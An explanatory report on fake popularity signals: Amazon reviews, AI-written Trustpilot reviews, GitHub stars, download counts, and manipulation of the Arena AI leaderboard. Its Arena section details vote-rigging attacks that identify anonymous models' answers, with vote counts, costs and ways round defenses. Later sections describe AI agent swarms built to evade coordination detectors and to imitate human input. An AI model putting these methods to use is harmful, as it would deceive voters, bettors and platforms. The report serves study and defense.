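Sherry He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. The median product had been on sale for five months, and the average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Earlier fake reviews may have raised some of those ratings.

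After a seller started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results, so the fake reviews could influence even shoppers who never read them. The products kept most of that gain in rank for at least two months after the seller stopped buying reviews.

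These changes don't prove that the reviews caused the extra sales, because many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. The researchers found a better comparison in March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then and got almost no increase in reviews. The researchers compared the sales ranks of these products with those of products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Sales rank is a product's position in Amazon's list of products by sales, so a lower number means higher sales.

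Compared with the unlucky products, the others improved their sales rank by about 31%. (The 2021 draft reports a 45.5% reduction, but a change of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale is a 31% reduction. The 45.5% is how much higher the unlucky products' rank was than it would have been with the fake reviews.) When the researchers reran the analysis as if the mass deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, the gap disappeared, as it should if the reviews caused it. The main weakness is that the group had only 74 products, whose sellers were recruiting reviewers just as the pandemic changed what people bought. The analysis adjusts for weekly changes that affected all products, but not for changes in demand for particular kinds of product.

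After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' sales fell, and average ratings dropped below where they had been when the buying began. This is evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews may work like advertising and help good new products get noticed, because good products should have kept their high ratings. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their sellers started recruiting reviewers, over 20% of new ratings were one star two months after the recruiting ended. Some of those customers may have been reacting to inflated expectations rather than to a bad product, but either way the reviews had misled them. In the version of their paper that *Marketing Science* published in 2022, He and colleagues conclude that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products.

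Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, and sellers could keep the profit from sales made before Amazon deleted the reviews.

Amazon may also have mixed incentives. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) used a model of shoppers' choices to estimate the effects of different policies. In the model, fake reviews take sales from honest sellers and ultimately harm Amazon too. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that quietly deleting fakes is the worst policy for Amazon's revenue in the short run, because it reduces sales of the promoted products without making shoppers trust ratings more. The most profitable policy would be to convince shoppers that Amazon polices fakes strictly while blocking only enough of them to make that claim believable,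 though the model doesn't show that Amazon does this.

### Measuring AI-written reviews

The Facebook recruits wrote their reviews before ChatGPT existed. The best recent evidence on AI is *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), which analyzes 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. The researchers compared reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices, rather than trying to recognize AI-written text.

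Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can link it to a real transaction. The other 40% of reviews are easier to fake, so if fakers were using AI, unverified reviews should have changed after those dates, but not verified ones. The results roughly fit this prediction, as unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. If that rise applied evenly to the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews in the ten weeks after OpenAI's announcements, it would mean about 1,900 extra one-star reviews.

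Lerman and colleagues suspect that businesses use AI mainly to attack competitors. This would be expensive on Amazon, where a seller would have to buy a rival's product at full price to leave a verified one-star review. An unverified Trustpilot review requires no purchase. Trustpilot also removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filters may be better at catching businesses that praise themselves than those that attack competitors.

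The effect came from new models and not from price cuts. That makes sense for price cuts, because at OpenAI's March 2023 price, a dollar already bought over 10,000 reviews of Trustpilot's average length, 33 words, not counting the instructions to the model. But it's hard to see why a new model would matter within a week, since older models could already write a 33-word complaint. The researchers also expected AI to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change.

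Some of the model releases also coincided with events that could have angered customers. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on July 18, 2024, and the next day a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world. Another release came a week before Christmas, when late parcels make customers angry. Businesses often invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while angry ones may post unverified reviews on their own, so a bad week could lower unverified ratings even if AI played no part. If those two weeks account for much of the effect, it is weak evidence of fake reviews. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound on AI activity, but that is true only if AI caused the change.

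Their method can't estimate what share of all reviews AI wrote. A text classifier, which labels each review as human or AI-written, could estimate this, but its errors could easily be as large as the share itself. *Gen-Review* (2025) tested a classifier called Binoculars on academic peer reviews, using a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. Binoculars caught all the reviews that the researchers had generated with AI. It also flagged some reviews submitted to a conference, but the researchers couldn't check whether AI had written those. At that 1% error rate, a classifier would flag about 138,000 of the Trustpilot reviews even if people had written every one.

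The error rate could also be much higher than 1%, because a 33-word review gives a classifier little text to judge. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon books, warns that the accuracy of such tools varies sharply with how someone produced the text. For example, a classifier trained on reviews written entirely by AI might miss AI-written reviews that a person had edited.

As with public comments, even a perfect classifier of AI text would not measure fraud, because the Facebook recruits wrote their fake reviews by hand. Brett Hollenbeck, who co-wrote the Amazon study, points out in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong reason to make their reviews look authentic.

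AI can also increase the influence of fake reviews written by people. The working paper *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that the AI summaries shops display above their reviews lean toward the opinions in fake reviews.

### The law on fake reviews

Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States, but since October 21, 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule specifically against them. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six banned practices. Businesses may not:

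- create, buy or sell reviews from people who don't exist or never used the product
- pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative
- let insiders post reviews without saying who they are
- run a review site that only pretends to be independent
- suppress negative reviews
- buy or sell fake followers, likes or views

The FTC can now go straight to federal court and seek over $53,000 per violation. The ban on reviews by nonexistent customers applies whether a person or a language model wrote the text.

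By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that on December 22 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name.

In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. It also alleged that bots had posted "software-generated comments" on TruHeight's Facebook and Instagram pages, but didn't say whether the software was a language model. The settlement set a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because TruHeight couldn't pay. The company and its two owners have to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. That would be $250 per review if there were 3,000 fake reviews,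 though the payment also covers the false health claims. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair companies and giving them five-star reviews.

The FTC has backed away from punishing companies that sell AI writing tools. In 2024 its commissioners voted 3–2 to bar Rytr, which makes one, from selling any service that generates reviews. In December 2025 the agency reversed itself, Mondaq reports, because it had decided that the original complaint was legally inadequate and the order "unduly burdens AI innovation". Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was chairman by then. A business that posts a tool's output as customers' opinions still breaks the rule.

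Britain has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and misleading ways of displaying ratings since April 2025. Without going to court, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can rule that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In *Fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA announced its first five investigations under these rules in March 2026. None of the five involves allegations about AI. The CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write reviews, whether Pasta Evangelists gave discounts for five-star ratings, and whether Just Eat's system inflated some ratings. It is also investigating Autotrader and the review company Feefo, which handled one-star reviews that Autotrader may not have published.

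*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that all five cases were still open in mid-October, and the settlements it describes concern pricing. The CMA may have achieved more so far without fines. After it wrote to 54 companies that publish reviews, 90% made changes. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Google promised in January 2025 to improve its handling of fake reviews and penalize businesses that benefit from them.

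The CMA also advises shoppers to be suspicious of reviews that feel "a bit too slick". This probably won't help much. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could reliably tell AI-written product reviews from real ones.

### Six million suspected fake stars

Giving a GitHub project a star takes one click, and merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, looked for them in public records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. (The lead author is Hao He, not the Sherry He who studied Amazon.) Their software, StarScout, searches for two patterns of behavior:

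- **Low activity.** An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then does nothing else.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same projects. Each project gets stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

Sellers of fake GitHub stars have trouble avoiding both low-activity accounts and lockstep, in which groups of accounts star the same repositories at around the same time. New accounts opened for each order show little activity, but reusing accounts produces lockstep because customers expect their stars within a certain time.

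The six million in the title are all the stars that match either pattern. Some come from real people who opened an account, starred one project and lost interest. Sellers' accounts also seem to star popular projects that never paid them, to look normal. To find likely buyers, the researchers kept only projects where suspect stars made up over a tenth of all stars. Each project also needed at least one month with more than 50 suspect stars, making up over half of that month's total. This left 3.81 million stars, given by 301,000 accounts to 18,617 projects.

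Fake stars became more common in 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake-star campaign. But fake stars were only about 1% of all stars, and only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns appeared in the researchers' records of GitHub's "Trending" page.

### How reliable the labels are

Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known network of accounts that promoted malicious software, because buying stars for the test would have funded the sellers. StarScout found 81% of the network's projects and 76% of its accounts. It might do worse against sellers with more realistic accounts.

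It is harder to tell how many of the flagged projects are innocent. By January 2025, 90% of flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of other projects with at least 50 stars. Among flagged accounts, 57% had disappeared, compared with 3.5% of ordinary ones. These gaps suggest that most projects StarScout flags have something wrong with them. But GitHub may have removed many for containing malware or pirated software, so the deletions don't prove that anyone bought stars.

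The low-activity pattern is weak evidence by itself. Before the researchers added stricter conditions, only 14% of the projects it identified had disappeared. The researchers also warn that even if StarScout were right about 99% of projects, it would wrongly flag about 180, and they say its evidence alone doesn't justify punishing anyone.

### Malware and short-lived popularity

Many of the vanished projects had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The researchers infer from the names, and from similar projects still online, that most were probably traps for people who download such software. One project, with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, was presented as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Of the surviving projects the researchers examined by hand, 23% were spam or malicious.

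Buying stars did little to help legitimate projects attract real ones. The researchers estimated how the fake stars a project gained in one month related to the real stars it gained later. If a project doubled its fake stars in a month, it would get about 5% more real stars the next month, 2% more the month after, and about 3% fewer from then on. Doubling its real stars would bring 29% more real stars the next month, and the effect would stay positive.

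These are correlations, and a project's weakness may lead it to buy stars and also keep it from attracting users. The long-term loss is therefore poor evidence that buying stars damages a project. The short-term gain is so small that it hardly matters whether the stars caused it. Someone spreading malware doesn't need lasting popularity, though, and about 84% of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days.

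### Faked download counts

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) provides better evidence on cause and effect because it reports a randomized experiment. The experiment used PyPI, the main public library of Python software packages. In June 2023, the researchers had a script download 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times each. PyPI's official statistics counted these downloads, but the higher numbers didn't lead other people to download the packages more. A hundred extra downloads may have been too few for anyone to notice, so adding many more might still work.

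Faking a package's popularity can pay even if no programmer is fooled. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy et al., 2025) describes a scheme called tea that rewards the maintainers of important open-source packages. Tea ranks a package partly by how many others depend on it, so people can raise their own package's rank by publishing many packages that depend on it. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party gains influence over a system by appearing as many separate participants. The researchers found that most of the highest-ranked projects on tea's test network had since disappeared from npm, the JavaScript package library, or been replaced there by a security placeholder.

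### What AI adds to each kind of fake

| Fake unit | What it takes | What AI makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Amazon review | A purchase, an established account, text and often photos | The text and perhaps the photos |
| Unverified Trustpilot review | An account and text | The text |
| GitHub star | An account | Almost nothing |
| Package download | A short script | Almost nothing |

AI writing helps most with faking unverified reviews, because writing the text is most of the work once the faker has an account. On Amazon, it would save the recruited reviewer a few minutes, but the seller in the $25 example would still pay $19.37 per review.

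The seller could save much more by using AI agents to run its own shopper accounts, because then it wouldn't have to give the product away. Each review would cost $3.64 in sales tax and Amazon's commission, plus shipping and the account. But the Facebook sellers wanted reviewers with American accounts and a history of reviews. An AI agent could build such a history only by buying things and waiting, and it would still need a payment card and an address for each account.

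A star needs no text, and as with other fake engagement, the main expense is the account. The GitHub study does not connect the 2024 surge to AI agents. But about one in six of the surviving promoted projects that the researchers examined involved AI, and many of these were startup products or code for academic papers.

AI agents could, however, make the accounts look more convincing. About 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing except give stars. Very few reported bugs or proposed changes to code, which used to take some skill but which AI agents can now do cheaply. A seller who used agents could avoid the low-activity pattern, but delivering thousands of stars on time from the same accounts would still produce the lockstep pattern.

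## Votes that rank AI models

Voters on Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, don't know which models they are judging, whereas anyone who buys GitHub stars can choose which project gets them. An Arena user enters a question or a task, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena now compares about 300 models and that its main ranking, for text, uses more than 5 million votes.

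### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A) / 400))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of models A and B. Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B. Under the formula, a model that is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time, so A's score will be 100 points higher than B's. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so 1,200 and 1,100 fit these votes as well as 1,300 and 1,200.

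If A had won by only 510 votes to 490, it would lead by 7 points, and 21 false votes for B would put B ahead. A few dozen false answers can reverse a close poll in the same way.

Arena scores hundreds of models by looking for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. A win against a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win against a weak one. A vote can also affect models that weren't in the comparison. For example, if someone votes for a weak model C over model B, B's score falls, and model A, which was ranked below B, may overtake it.

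### What a high rank is worth

Fleisig and colleagues write that such rankings influence which models people use, how much publicity companies get and whether investors fund them. They don't give an example of an investment that depended on a ranking. Arena also makes money from its reputation. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Arena's customers presumably include companies whose models it ranks.

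The link to money is more direct on Polymarket, where people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Polymarket settles these bets using Arena's ranking, according to the rules on Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* An earlier contract paid out on the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2025, as Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows. In a similar market for October 2026, traders gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic 23%, as 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

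These bets don't account for the uncertainty in the scores. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which shows the best and worst ranks the model could hold within the margins of error. But even when two models are too close to separate, the company whose model has the higher score wins the bet. If the scores are exactly equal, the company that comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

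Spotify's daily chart counts only that day's plays, so one burst of fake plays could put the song "Earrings" at number one. A model's Arena score depends on votes collected over a longer time, so a faker has more real votes to outweigh. But Arena can list a new model after as few as 1,000 votes, which leaves fewer to outweigh, and new models often compete for first place.

### Two simulated attacks

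In January 2025, two research groups published studies of how false votes could change Arena's ranking. Both had warned Arena several months earlier. They added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes and recalculated the scores, to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that software could recognize a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The paper's simulated attacker voted for that model whenever the software flagged one of its answers and otherwise didn't vote.

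| Change in rank | False votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack takes more work than the "roughly a thousand votes" in the study's summary suggests. With 129 models paired at random, any one model appears in about one comparison in 65, so the attacker has to request 45,000 comparisons to cast 696 useful votes. At a minute each, that would take a person 750 hours. Software could do the work, and an AI agent could ask varied questions that look like those of ordinary users.

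The attack would need fewer comparisons if Arena showed the attacker's chosen model more often. In April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still listed showing new and leading models more often as an example of how Arena might adjust the pairing.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also used the comparisons that Huang's attacker skipped, which didn't include the chosen model. Their software tried to identify both models in every comparison and cast whichever vote would help the chosen model most. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 comparisons raised the chosen model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it.

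Min and colleagues write in their summary that "hundreds" of votes are enough to improve a model's rank, but their main tests used 20,000. They count every comparison as a vote, so the comparable figure from Huang is the 45,000 comparisons, not the 696 votes. The two results still measure different things. In several of Min's tests, the promoted model started in 92nd place, where many models have similar scores and a small gain can move one past several others. Moving from second place to first, which is what matters for a bet, can be harder.

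In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the software had to guess their identities, Min's two methods raised a model's rank by an average of five and three places. The researchers also tested the software on answers from the live site, and it correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360. They did not try to change the live ranking.

### What the defenses would cost a faker

Huang and colleagues estimated that without any defenses the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the software that recognizes the model. Arena already had some defenses, including bot detection and limits on how much each user could do. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. With such defenses, the cost is

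cost = (N / m) × account + N × action + software

If each account may make m comparisons, an attacker who wants to make N comparisons needs N / m accounts, rounded up. Suppose Arena allowed 50 comparisons per account and required a phone number. The attacker would need 900 accounts to make 45,000 comparisons. At 26 cents each, the average price of an American phone verification, the codes would cost $234. Logins would stop someone with a lot to gain only if the limit were much lower or Arena rejected most fake accounts.

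The researchers also suggested ignoring votes on questions that someone had already used. They estimated that preparing to recognize the model's answer to each new question would cost about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 comparisons. The estimate is probably too high, because Min's software could recognize answers to questions it hadn't trained on. It got 161 of 180 right on the live site, compared with 167 of 180 for familiar questions.

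Arena can also look for unusual voting patterns. Someone who always prefers one model and otherwise votes at random is easy to notice, but a careful faker can avoid detection by following the public ranking in all other comparisons. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out from real users. The alterations would make the ranking less accurate, and in a close race they could decide who wins a bet.

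Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model that was very likely to lose. At its strictest setting, the filter reduced their attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But it would also discard honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the filter would remove every new vote for the weaker model and make the stronger one look unbeatable.

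Fleisig and colleagues studied the problem again in November 2026, using a public set of about 100,000 past votes on 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same move in a ranking with 5 million votes might take up to 100,000 false votes. Arena's rankings for coding and web search have far fewer votes than its text ranking, so they are easier to manipulate.

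The study also found that a model's supporters can raise its rank without false votes, by asking many questions in a language or subject the model handles well and voting honestly for the best answer. In the simulation, this raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. A filter for dishonest votes wouldn't catch these votes, so the researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight.

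### Private tests and selective publication

AI companies can gain an advantage on Arena without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March.

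Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score can inflate that score even if the versions are all equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. The average score will be about right, but the highest will typically be about 20 points too high. With a 20-point lead, the model would appear to win 53% of its comparisons against an equally good opponent, instead of 50%.

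Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this random variation.

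Arena had a better case against the study's simulation, in which private testing raised scores by far more. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. But companies get much of their publicity at launch, and a bet may settle before enough new votes come in to correct the score.

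The two sides also disagree about whether choosing the best version is a problem. Arena argues that a good test should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the winning version is also better for ordinary users, but a company may be choosing the one that best suits Arena's voters. Arena also said that a policy it had published in March 2024 let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some companies knew about the option.

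In an early reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores secret.

Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%. They also trained one model without Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, the first model had a win rate of 23.5% and the second 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment suggests that the data is valuable, but it doesn't show how much a company would gain in the live ranking.

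### Arena's rules and the bets in 2026

Arena has not adopted the study's main proposals, which were to publish every private score and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company test several versions privately and gives the results only to that company. But since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it has marked the score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. A preliminary score still appears in the ranking, so it could affect a bet.

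Other rules deal with companies that test one model and release another. A company that wants Arena to publish a model's score before the model's public release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. It must release that version within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Otherwise, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes to how it handles votes:

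- Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.
- In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. It also started removing duplicate votes in the image and video rankings.
- Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the resulting videos.
- In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It corrects these for users' tendency to favor the answer on the left.

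The last change gives Arena more real votes, so a faker would need more fake votes to outweigh them. Arena said the filter for unusual voters was meant to remove arbitrary votes, so the filter doesn't prove that anyone had been rigging the ranking.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed any large manipulation of Arena's live ranking through false votes. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts. Outsiders can't rule out manipulation, though, because Arena publishes its ranking software but only a fraction of its data.

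If Arena noticed suspicious votes just before a bet settled, it might be able to delay the payout by taking the ranking offline while it investigated. Under the Polymarket rules for the end of 2026, the market stays open if the ranking is offline at the scheduled time and settles on the first check after it returns. But the rules do not require Arena to take the ranking down, and any false vote it misses would count like any other.

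One of Kalshi's contracts on AI models relies on LiveBench, a set of automated tests, rather than on votes. It pays according to which company leads LiveBench's coding ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Fake accounts can't change these scores. Companies could train their models to do well on the tests, so LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions to make memorized answers less useful. As with Kalshi's bets on Spotify charts, corrections after the deadline don't count.

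## How fake activity is detected and how fakers adapt

Arena discards votes from users whose choices look statistically unusual, and most operators of public counts have a similar filter. So far, operators and investigators have relied on five kinds of evidence: totals that break a normal pattern, accounts that act together, device and network signals, the content itself, and answers from the people named. AI agents weaken some of these kinds of evidence much more than others.

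### Five kinds of evidence

Anyone can look for unusual totals without access to the accounts behind them. Caleb Davies noticed that the whole rise in "Earrings" came from the United States, and Bubblemaps found that no other weather station near Charles de Gaulle airport had recorded the suspicious spike. This method works only if someone adds up the right total. Michael Smith's scheme stood out in the MLC's totals for each songwriter, but not in the plays of any one song. AI agents barely weaken the method, because fakers who use them still have to change the number. However, it misses fakes when a small change is enough to alter the result, as in a close poll.

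Investigators can also compare accounts with one another, as StarScout did on GitHub. Smith's bot accounts should have been easy to find this way, since they all played songs that hardly anyone else played. Researchers disagree about how well this method will work against AI agents.

Device and network signals, such as the address a connection comes from and details of the browser, can expose fakes that nobody could recognize by reading. Most of the fake comments in Weiss's Medicaid experiment, for example, came from one address. Smith avoided this problem with virtual private networks. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) explains that such signals are imprecise because a website's operator can see a request but not the person behind it, and many people may share one address. (Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots.) AI agents still need devices and addresses, so they do little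 to weaken these signals. Checks on typing and mouse movements are more vulnerable, because an agent can imitate both.

AI has weakened evidence from the content more than any other kind. Repeated wording made many of the 2017 comments to the FCC look suspicious, but Weiss's judges couldn't tell a small language model's comments from real ones. Some AI text is still recognizable. In *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), a language model imitated 100 real channels on the messaging service Telegram, and a classifier told the imitations from real posts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers knew which model they were looking for, and a platform usually doesn't. Plays and stars have no text to examine.

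The remaining method is to ask the people named whether the activity was theirs. South Coast's staff did this and found people who knew nothing about the comments in their names, which analyzing the text could not have shown. The method fails if the person took part in the fraud, as Amazon's paid reviewers did. AI agents don't weaken it if the investigator finds the contact details independently, but they can answer emails sent to an address the faker supplied.

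### When fakes stop looking alike

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) argues that AI will undermine the search for coordinated accounts. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work toward a shared goal with little human oversight. The agents vary their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions and can operate on several platforms at once.

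Detectors of coordination look for accounts that are unlikely to be so similar by chance. A swarm whose accounts have different faces, slang and daily rhythms lacks that similarity. A more sensitive detector would also flag real political movements, whose members post about the same things in sudden bursts. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate those bursts. They still recommend constant monitoring with public audits, because catching even some swarms makes manipulation riskier and more expensive.

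Antonakaki and Ioannidis's article is mostly a forecast, but they tested part of it. They collected over a million real messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They then added 5 to 20 fake channels at a time, which spread invented claims written by a language model. Because they had made the fakes, they knew which channels a detector should find.

Three simple detectors each checked for one feature: identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting. Each worked very well on campaigns with that feature and was useless on the rest. A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts in English and Russian. It found every campaign that pushed its message often, even when each channel used its own words, but mostly missed campaigns that pushed theirs less often. For those campaigns, on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was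 fake.

The detector would have had to flag about 30 real channels to catch eight of the ten fake ones in one quiet campaign. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels on "alternative geopolitics", 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies are coordinated in a sense, so they can look like fake ones.

AI agents may also be more alike than their owners want. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which ten AI agents promoted a candidate among 40 ordinary users. The promoters' posts had a similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical), compared with 0.62 for the ordinary users' posts. The promoters also re-shared the same posts about three times as consistently. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda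 Campaigns*, reports that the researchers therefore think platforms can detect such groups by their joint behavior. But nobody had told these agents to avoid looking alike, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that real coordinated accounts already change their timing and language to resemble genuine communities.

Someone who fakes a count has less room for variety than a propagandist. A swarm can praise a candidate in many ways, but accounts that push a song up a chart all have to play that song. They can also play other music, which takes time and money, but they will still have that song in common. So the argument in *Science* probably applies more to comments and conversations than to plays, stars or votes.

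Genuine users may also become harder to tell apart from a fake campaign if more people let AI write their posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their test in a fully simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote the ordinary posts as well. All the detectors failed, largely because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as real ones are.

### What AI campaigns have achieved so far

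The campaigns researchers have caught look much cruder than a swarm. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine influence campaigns for Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation. AI had made the campaigns faster and larger, but the quality was low and few real people engaged with them. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and some of its articles still contained instructions to the language model. Another network disguised the source of articles from Chinese state television but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

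The review is good evidence against claims that AI propaganda already dominates public debate. It is weaker evidence about what skilled operators can do, because it omits campaigns that escaped notice. Researchers also disagree about some known campaigns. France's agency for countering foreign interference, for example, considers that CopyCop has already become very visible.

Low engagement from real people also matters less to someone who only wants a high number. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI-generated voices. Some of its videos got no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. The channels still had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. They may have failed as propaganda, but they would have counted as very popular for a bet or payment that depended on views.

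### Buying fakes to test the platforms

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organization in Riga, has tested social media platforms since 2019 by buying fake engagement and observing the results. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts with no political content, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten vendors. They received about 99,000 fake interactions, not counting followers, and identified 30,011 accounts that had supplied fake engagement.

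The reported cost was €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction. A separate test with advertisements has the same reported total, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. But the ten payments to vendors that Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined came to about $230, so the true cost was probably similar. Views were the cheapest, and €10 could buy 156,000 of them on X.

| Platform | Price of a fake account | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Fake activity left after four weeks, 2024 | Fake activity left after four weeks, 2025 |
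|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 cents | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 cents | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 cents | 55% | 79% | 56% |
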